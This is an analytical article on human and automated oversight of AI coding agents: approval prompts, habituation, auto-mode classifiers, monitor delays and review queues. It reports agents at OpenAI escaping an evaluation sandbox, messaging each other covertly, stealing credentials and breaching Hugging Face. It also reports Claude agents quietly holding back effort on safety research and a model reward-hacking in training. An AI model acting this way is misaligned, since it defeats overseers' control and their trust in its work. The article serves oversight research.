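The first answer runs the command at once. The second also creates a standing rule, so the developer won't have to approve similar commands again. The third returns a refusal to the agent, which then looks for another way to free the space. A refusal is ambiguous, because the developer may mean "not this directory" or "stop deleting things". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that permission systems let users specify which they mean. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115.

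The prompt leaves out most of what the developer needs to know. It names the directory but not its owner, and nothing in the command shows whether a backup exists. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, which tells users less than a preview of a file change or a written plan would. Short commands can be as opaque as long ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

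Requiring approval also slows the agent down. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed the user's approval. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions stops about 72 times. If the user takes two minutes on average to notice and answer each prompt, the agent spends 2.4 hours waiting. A job left running overnight may stop at the first prompt.

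Approving each step can also slow and tire the user. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another reads every request and finds it exhausting.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people reject a dangerous command at a permission prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

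The testers refused it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model called a classifier decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two caught (800 for the classifier and 6 for the testers), and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
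|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone (89.0%).

The testers also helped least with the dangerous commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Multiplying miss rates can therefore overstate the value of a second check. Here it predicts that 9.5% of dangerous commands would get past both, but 10.4% did.

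Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the product's announcement, which is a reason for caution. The company doesn't say how many different commands the study used or who chose them. The choice matters because a classifier will do best on the kinds of danger its developers had in mind. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate from another test.

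The testers' score could be too low or too high as an estimate for ordinary users. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and a developer who sees a familiar directory in a deletion command might look harder. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and a command to delete `runs_0417` would be harder to catch because it looks like exactly what the developer asked for.

The 13.6% result isn't an estimate of how often a safety employee who reads escalated cases would catch the harm. Most of the prompts the testers saw were routine, and no monitor had flagged the harmful one. The safety employee opens a case because something may be wrong, can read the surrounding record, and has no coding task to get back to, though they may still miss the harm.

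### Approval rates and workarounds

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The comparison with plans is suggestive, but users may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design. The comparison does show that users push back when a proposal is readable and they have an opinion about it.

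Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Many users also write standing rules that allow any command beginning with `python`, which allows almost everything because Python can run any program. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had the same rule.

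Surveys also suggest that many people don't read prompts carefully. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people seldom notice their own inattention.

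Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not clearly more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asking about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A harmful action may never appear in the code, so a developer can inspect every changed line and still miss that the agent deleted a colleague's results.

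Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more prompts. The survey can't show why, but it suggests that another warning about dangerous commands won't make developers read their prompts.

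### The comparison of flagged sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

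Unlike the tester study, this evidence comes from real work, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Those who do the most dangerous work may keep manual approval, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if they reviewed every prompt well. Less experienced users may also stay with whichever mode they started in.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose it flags 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions (invented numbers). The rate of serious harm would then be slightly higher in auto mode, at 0.72 per 1,000 sessions compared with 0.63 in manual mode.

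Grading by a model adds more uncertainty. The model has to infer from the record what the user wanted, and it could create part of the gap if it treats the two kinds of session differently. People could check for this by grading a sample without knowing the mode. An experiment that assigned the mode at random would give much stronger evidence about which mode is safer.

### Habituation

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt that recurs and is nearly always harmless. It was known from security warnings long before AI agents existed. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres when people saw a warning for only the second time.

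In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether the effect also appears in people's decisions. They asked students to install and rate phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the app store listed the permissions the app required. The students had to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz to show they knew the four. The 102 students in the analysis saw about five warnings a day.

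The students refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end. The rate fell to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in colour, layout or animation. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning with the unchanging design multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 0.973, so after 50 warnings the odds were about a quarter of their starting value (0.973⁵⁰ ≈ 0.25). With the changing design, the odds after 50 warnings were still more than half their starting value.

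More than a third of these warnings concerned risky apps, so the decline can't be due to risky apps being rare. At least part of it was a loss of attention, because changing the design made a difference even though nothing bad happened in either group when students installed a forbidden app. That lack of consequences may also have made students stop caring.

The tester study fits this pattern. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. In a later experiment by the same group, showing a dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third of what it had been. The fall among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, is about as large. The testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways, such as how fast they worked, so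 the prompts may not account for the whole fall.

Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, though not enough to prevent the overall decline.

Changing the design of prompts could also help users of agents, but only by getting them to notice the prompts. The students had a list of four forbidden permissions, so anyone who read the warning knew what to do. A red, zooming prompt for `runs_0417` would get the developer's attention but wouldn't show who owned `runs_0417`. Prompts with better content might help more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is only an association, and developers who inspect diffs may be more careful in general.

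Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on, so habituation during the session can't explain that rate. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from their daily work, and some may not have understood the command. Another likely reason is that they didn't expect anything dangerous.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss more targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it by asking people to look for tools in displays of overlapping photographs. People often missed the tools when they seldom appeared. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer.

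Later studies have found the effect in several settings, including expert work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed the same cancers much more often in the normal work than in that session. The researchers suggest in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

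People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* gives a reason to doubt that drowsiness is the full explanation. Participants looked for a common target and a rare one in the same task and missed the rare one more often. If they were only sleepy or careless, they should have missed both about equally often.

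Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises two changes in how people search when targets are rare. They demand more evidence before reporting a target, which reduces both hits and false alarms, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. Consistent with the second change, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people in eye-tracking studies of simulated baggage screening look at fewer objects in each image when threats are rare. Some misses may also be slips of the hand. In one laboratory task, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own errors, so an undo button might let reviewers reverse some hasty approvals before the action runs.

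A developer who answers approval prompts has good reason to make both changes, because even odd-looking commands are nearly always harmless. Finding a hammer in a picture is a different task from working out what a command will do, so the analogy is limited, but a user who approves `rm -rf` after reading the first few characters has stopped searching early.

People block a larger share of unwanted actions when such actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers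 refused dangerous commands.

Rarity is only one of the differences. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and participants saw only 18 prompts, too few for much habituation. Some approvals were also matters of taste. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful. The comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity, but it suggests that people reviewing prompts can do better than the testers' 13.6%.

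Trying harder is unlikely to fix the problem, because people have little voluntary control over this aspect of search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and others had earlier tried to counter the effect, such as slowing people down or having them search in pairs. Only one, inserting bursts of common targets with feedback, raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets raised detection, but false alarms rose almost threefold, to 20%. That is too many for a cancer service, which has to recall every suspected patient. A needless refusal at a permission prompt makes an agent retry once, so the same trade-off might be worth making there.

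### Letting a model answer the prompt

Anthropic and OpenAI have instead chosen to take most approval prompts away from users. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April.

According to Anthropic, auto mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Everything else goes to the classifier. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully and may allow it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After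 three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent's justifications from swaying the decision, but it also withholds relevant evidence. In the server case, the classifier would receive "You can delete old results from our project" and the deletion command, without the listing that shows `mkovacs` as the owner. It might still block the deletion, since the developer never mentioned `runs_0417`. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and then wrongly treated something the user said as authorisation. "You can delete old results" could cause the same mistake.

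An early version of the classifier performed as follows:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by agents. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which is consistent with the 11% in the tester study. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, later tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

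In Codex Auto-review, the agent runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act without asking, and needs approval only for actions that would reach outside it. A second agent reviews each request, considering what the user wanted and how much damage the action could do. In OpenAI's snapshot, this reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused requests and stopped to ask the user about the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction, which is in line with the company's general figure of about 200.

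Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did too much. They also write that people misled it during testing, that it doesn't guarantee security, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions. It has no access to what the agent does inside the sandbox.

Under both systems, users still receive a few prompts, but only when a model has already objected to something. Fewer prompts should mean less habituation, and a higher share of them should matter. But people did not judge prompts better in the closest test, which was a second group in Yan's experiment. For this group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% among people who had to approve everything.

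### What an independent check is worth

One objection to automated review is that it removes a check from outside the system. The same company builds the agent and the classifier, and models with similar training may share blind spots. A developer may know something nobody told the agent, such as that colleagues keep results on the shared server. If the classifier misunderstands the developer's instruction the same way the agent did, no one will see the command before it runs.

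In the tester study, this outside check stopped only six extra commands. But the testers didn't know the code, so they lacked the local knowledge that makes a user's check independent. The study is good evidence that people don't pay much attention to prompts, but much weaker evidence about what an attentive user would add.

How much a careful user could add depends on the commands that the classifier allows:

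share that gets past both = classifier's miss rate × share of its misses that the user approves

The testers approved 110 of the 116 misses (94.8%), so 10.4% got past both (11.0% × 94.8%). A user who knew the system well and refused half of the misses would reduce this to 5.5%. Anthropic accepts the point and calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

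Few people check every action carefully, though, and doing so would take a lot of time. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. The 1,053 dangerous commands would then be spread across about 10.5 million prompts, and the testers would make one of their six extra catches for every 1.75 million prompts. At five seconds a prompt, that is about 2,400 hours of review for each extra dangerous command stopped. The user who refused half of the classifier's misses would still need about 250 hours for each one. Both figures would be higher with careful reading, which takes longer than five seconds a prompt.

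Human review makes more sense for actions where a mistake would be worst. Anthropic advises users to still review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Waiting for approval matters less there than losing a database, and such changes may be rare enough for people to stay alert.

But high stakes don't guarantee careful review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. If a production change appears as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, in the same box as the 59 before it, the reviewer probably won't check it closely.

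Rules set in advance could avoid this if users make them firm. A third group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money, before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Their rate of blocking unwanted actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, although some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended.

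Auto mode lets users add hard denials, which block a kind of action even if the user has asked for it. If a hard denial covers deleting production tables, a developer who wants to delete one has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves. Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues already work this way. One asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand.

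## Reviewing after the action, and the cost of delay

Companies let agents take most actions without asking anyone, so a person who checks an action usually sees it after it has run. By then the agent may have finished its task or taken hundreds of other actions. What the reviewer can still prevent depends on how late they are and whether anyone can reverse what the agent did.

### Three delays

Suppose the agent on the shared server deletes `runs_0417` at 14:00. The monitor flags the deletion at 14:20, a safety employee opens the case at 16:00, and at 17:00 someone stops the agent and starts restoring the directory. Pistillo and colleagues divide such delays into three parts: from action to flag (20 minutes here), from flag to review (100 minutes), and from review to remedy (60 minutes).

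The delay before an action is flagged depends on software, mainly on when the monitor runs and whether it reads the action at all. Once the action is flagged, the wait for review depends on how many reviewers are on duty and how many cases are ahead in the queue. The reviewer then needs time to understand the case, and the authority and a tool to stop the agent.

Responding faster once a problem is discovered reduces exposure very little when most of the delay comes before discovery. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case involving people rather than AI agents, in which contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The key worked for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Responding twice as fast would have shortened the exposure by about 0.2%.

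### Published response times

OpenAI has published a 30-minute figure for its internal monitoring, which covers the automated monitor's review but not the additional wait for a human reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 account that the monitor reviews a conversation within 30 minutes of its completion. If the 30 minutes start only when the whole conversation ends, a harmful action early in a six-hour session could go unflagged for more than six hours.

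OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives two further 30-minute limits, which apply to people. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. If all three limits applied to one case and each step took the full 30 minutes, 90 minutes would pass between the end of the conversation and the pause.

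Anthropic's routine review runs on a longer timescale. In a statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote, the company says that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript's creation, and within a few days during early deployments. These periods include the delays before flagging and before review, but not the time taken to remedy a problem. The company does not say how long the remaining cases take.

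The most complete set of times comes from an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, in which an agent contacted a chatbot outside its permitted environment. The last column of this table shows how many actions an agent could take in each period if it took one every ten seconds:

| Delay | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Action to flag | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 90 |
| Flag to start of review | 3 minutes | 18 |
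| Start of review to end of run | 2.5 hours | 900 |

The monitor and the reviewer both responded quickly, but almost nine-tenths of the total time passed after the reviewer opened the case. Pistillo and colleagues do not explain these 2.5 hours, which include reading the record, deciding and stopping the run. The reviewer may have needed two hours to understand the record, or may have decided in ten minutes and then struggled to get the run stopped. A company would fix the first problem with clearer records and the second with a stop button, so it should also log the time of the decision to tell which problem it has.

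Most of those 900 actions might be harmless, but each is another chance to do irreversible damage. If one in 1,000 of a misbehaving agent's actions did such damage, the chance of at least one such action would be about 10% by the time the reviewer opened the case and 64% by the end of the run.

A week would allow more than 60,000 actions at the same pace, but few runs last that long. Delay still causes harm after the agent has finished, because colleagues build on its results, other agents repeat the mistake, and backups expire. If the shared server keeps deleted files for five days, a reviewer who opens the case on the second day can save `runs_0417`, but by the seventh day it's too late. A company can prevent such losses without hiring anyone by keeping backups and logs for longer than its slowest review takes.

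### The reviewer's queue

Reviewers can be slow even when they read quickly, because cases wait behind other cases. Queueing theory has a standard formula for a single server, in this case one reviewer:

mean time in system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Time in the system runs from a case's arrival until the reviewer finishes it. The service rate is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour of steady work. For a reviewer who clears 10 an hour, the formula gives:

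| Arrivals an hour | Share of time busy | Mean time per case | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | Under 1% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 37% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 61% |

The reviewer spends an average of six minutes on each case at both arrival rates, and the rest of the time a case takes is waiting. Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals an hour adds 19% more work but makes each case take four times as long. Cases arrive unevenly, so even a busy reviewer sometimes has nothing to do, and they can't save that time for the next rush. As the reviewer gets closer to full capacity, there are fewer gaps in which to catch up.

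The formula assumes that one reviewer works without breaks and takes cases in order of arrival. It also assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. The result is a long-run average, which exists only if the arrival rate is below the service rate. With 11 arrivals an hour, the queue would grow by one case every hour on average.

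These assumptions often fail in practice, which makes the wait longer. A flag raised on Friday evening may sit until Monday if nobody is on call. Flags also come in bursts, because one misbehaving agent, or several agents that share a faulty instruction, can set off many of them.

Suppose 100 extra flags arrive at once and the reviewer can read 10 an hour. If 8 new flags also arrive each hour, the backlog shrinks by only 2 an hour and takes about 50 working hours to clear. If an average of 9.5 arrive each hour, it takes about 200. Pistillo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an incident produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 a week. Those flags alone would take 100 weeks to read.

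They concede staff could probably work faster in an emergency. Flags from one incident also tend to concern the same behaviour, so a reviewer who understands the first few may be able to stop the agents responsible and close the rest together. A burst of flags is most dangerous when it hides an unrelated case, because the reviewer has no reason to look for one.

Anthropic describes falling behind on a queue of this kind. The company trains its models on practice tasks called reinforcement learning environments, some of which are faulty and teach a model to cheat. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, and people ruled on them. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them and had begun to fall behind on fixing the faults. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to let reviewers catch up, and it rebuilt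 the review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

Adding a second reviewer can cut delay by much more than half. If two people share the queue at 9.5 arrivals an hour, the mean time per case falls from two hours to about eight minutes. Each reviewer then has no case to read for about half the day. That spare time lets them start on a new case at once, and they can also use it to reread cases they cleared earlier.

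A company with only one reviewer can put urgent cases first. If 9.5 cases arrive an hour, one in ten is urgent, and the reviewer always takes those next, urgent cases take about 12 minutes on average, while the others take 2.2 hours instead of 2. This is a very good trade if the monitor rates severity correctly, but if it labels the deletion of `runs_0417` as routine clean-up, that case waits with the others.

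If a company reads a fixed number of cases a week, as Anthropic appears to, it can keep its review times short without reading more cases, because it measures those times only for the cases it chose to read.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report includes a detailed record of when its staff received warnings and what they did about them:

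| Date | Detection and response |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | A new alert follows the failure of a shared server. Responders find an administrator-level break-in, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
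| 7 July | The cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and begins containment |

On 27 June, staff promptly reviewed an alert and traced it to the right evaluation, but the run continued. Activity that would be alarming elsewhere may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July intrusion, which came from later runs that used a different weakness, but it would have given staff a reason to ask what else the agents were doing.

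Staff also responded quickly on 5 July, taking the server offline the same day. They repaired the damage without fully understanding the behaviour that had caused it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see how significant the communication between agents was. The evaluations restarted two days later, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

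On 19 July, agents kept acting while people investigated an alert that came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys to other systems, and by 16:48 one had created an administrator account. In the first hours of 20 July, roughly half a day after the alert, OpenAI's responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They couldn't undo the agents' reading of the secrets. Shutting down the related models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had finished on 23 July, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

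OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but it would shorten only the delay before the flag. The alert of 27 June had also reached people, and the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The rule about pausing within 30 minutes is the more important change, because a run with a severe alert now stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false.

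Stopping the agent also means that responders no longer have to reach a verdict quickly to limit the damage. They can take an afternoon to review the evidence, though some working time is lost. OpenAI is also building tools that stop every workload of a given type, and a mechanism that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

Anthropic found a similar error in its own review of training environments. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Response times don't reveal this kind of mistake, because a flag wrongly dismissed within minutes counts as a prompt review even though the harm continues.

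### Three days without a flag

Sometimes no case reaches the queue. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes an experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. The details that follow are second-hand, from the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, which gives the fullest account. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a refusal to look for new misalignment techniques among the cases in Anthropic's report.

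The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. Researchers seldom dealt with the agents directly and followed progress through scores, datasets and summaries. One agent became concerned that it was helping to evade safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop searching for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

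Faster reviewers would have made no difference, because nothing had been flagged. The scoring system measured only the datasets the agents submitted, which were acceptable, so it missed the work the agents had chosen not to do. Yet the explanation was written in plain language in a notebook the researchers could open. Someone who read the notebook daily would probably have found it within a day.

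The direct harm was small, since the researchers could repeat the work. It would have been greater if nobody had looked, because the team might have concluded that the agents searched thoroughly and found few new techniques. According to the commentary, Anthropic was troubled that the agents had held back effort on safety research without anyone noticing at first, and that the behaviour had spread from one agent to others. Daily reading also works only while agents write down what they are doing.

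Published response times exclude cases like this because they are measured from a flag or cover only transcripts that somebody reviewed. According to the commentary, detection systems were almost never the first to reveal the problem in the failures Anthropic describes. Companies may therefore have a good idea of how quickly they respond to harm their monitors catch, but know very little about their response times for other harm.

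Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had the same gap. thezvi objects that the company did not notice that its models had unintended internet access, or that they had broken into real systems, until OpenAI's incident prompted a search of old records. Anthropic explains that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company to ask whether anyone had noticed anything unusual before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The second question is worth asking at any company, because problems recorded in a log may go unnoticed if nobody is responsible for reading it.

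### What a late reviewer can still do

How much a delay matters depends on how the harm builds up:

total harm = harm done at once + harm per hour × hours until somebody stops it

A faster review reduces only the harm that has not yet happened. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, all the harm happens at once, and a review after a minute helps the owner no more than a review after a week. If the agent exposes a password, most of the harm may come later, when somebody uses it, so every hour saved helps.

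| What the agent did | What a late reviewer can arrange | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files that have a backup | Restore them | Changes made since the backup |
| Deleted files that have no backup | Tell the owner, who may be able to repeat the work | The files |
| Merged a harmful code change | Revert it and repair its effects | Time spent on results it corrupted |
| Exposed a password | Revoke it and check who used it | Anything somebody copied with it |
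| Sent private data outside the company | Notify the people affected and ask the recipient to delete it | Control over the copies |

The Hugging Face incident required most of these remedies. OpenAI's staff revoked credentials, removed the accounts the agents had created and rebuilt the compromised systems. They also notified Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found. This overlap helped both companies realize they were investigating the same incident. But the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and replacing credentials couldn't delete those copies.

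Late review can also correct the system that produced the harm. When the harm can't be reversed, preventing a repeat may be the most useful thing a late reviewer can do. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning during training to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. The company went back to a version saved before the model had learned this, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments responsible. The loss was modest, and the company could go back only because it had kept the earlier version.

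Reviewing actions afterward requires a record of them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters that block dangerous biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the same setting also switched off the logging of flags, so no flagged conversation went to a reviewer. The company still had the transcripts and could search them a year late. A Claude model marked 1,197 of them as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 that weren't from deliberate safety testing. By contrast, the unmonitored agent that deleted jobs on a cluster left no transcript to search.

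Actions can also become harder to reverse over time. A developer can undo an hour-old code change with one command. After a week, twenty later changes may depend on it, and someone has to work out which of them would break if it were undone. The same problem can arise when an agent makes 900 small edits in 2.5 hours, even if each edit would be easy to undo on its own.

### Four ways to arrange the check

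A company can have a person approve an agent's actions beforehand, have software block actions and a person review the blocks later, have software pause the agent until a person decides, or audit the records afterwards.

| Arrangement | Delay before a person decides | Interruption | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Seconds to hours, while the action waits | At every action that needs permission | All harm from the actions the person refuses |
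| Automatic block, human review later | Hours or days, but the blocked action never runs | At each flagged action | All harm from the blocked actions, though the agent may try another route |
| Automatic pause until a person decides | Minutes to days, while the whole run waits | The entire run stops at each flag | Harm from later actions, and from the flagged one if the pause comes first |
| Audit afterwards | Days or weeks | None | Continuing or repeated harm, and whatever people can reverse |

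Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions, one every ten seconds, which is just under three hours of work. On the earlier estimate, human approval would mean 72 prompts and 2.4 hours of waiting. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about ten actions. If it blocked them automatically, the agent would have to find another way each time but would never wait for a person.

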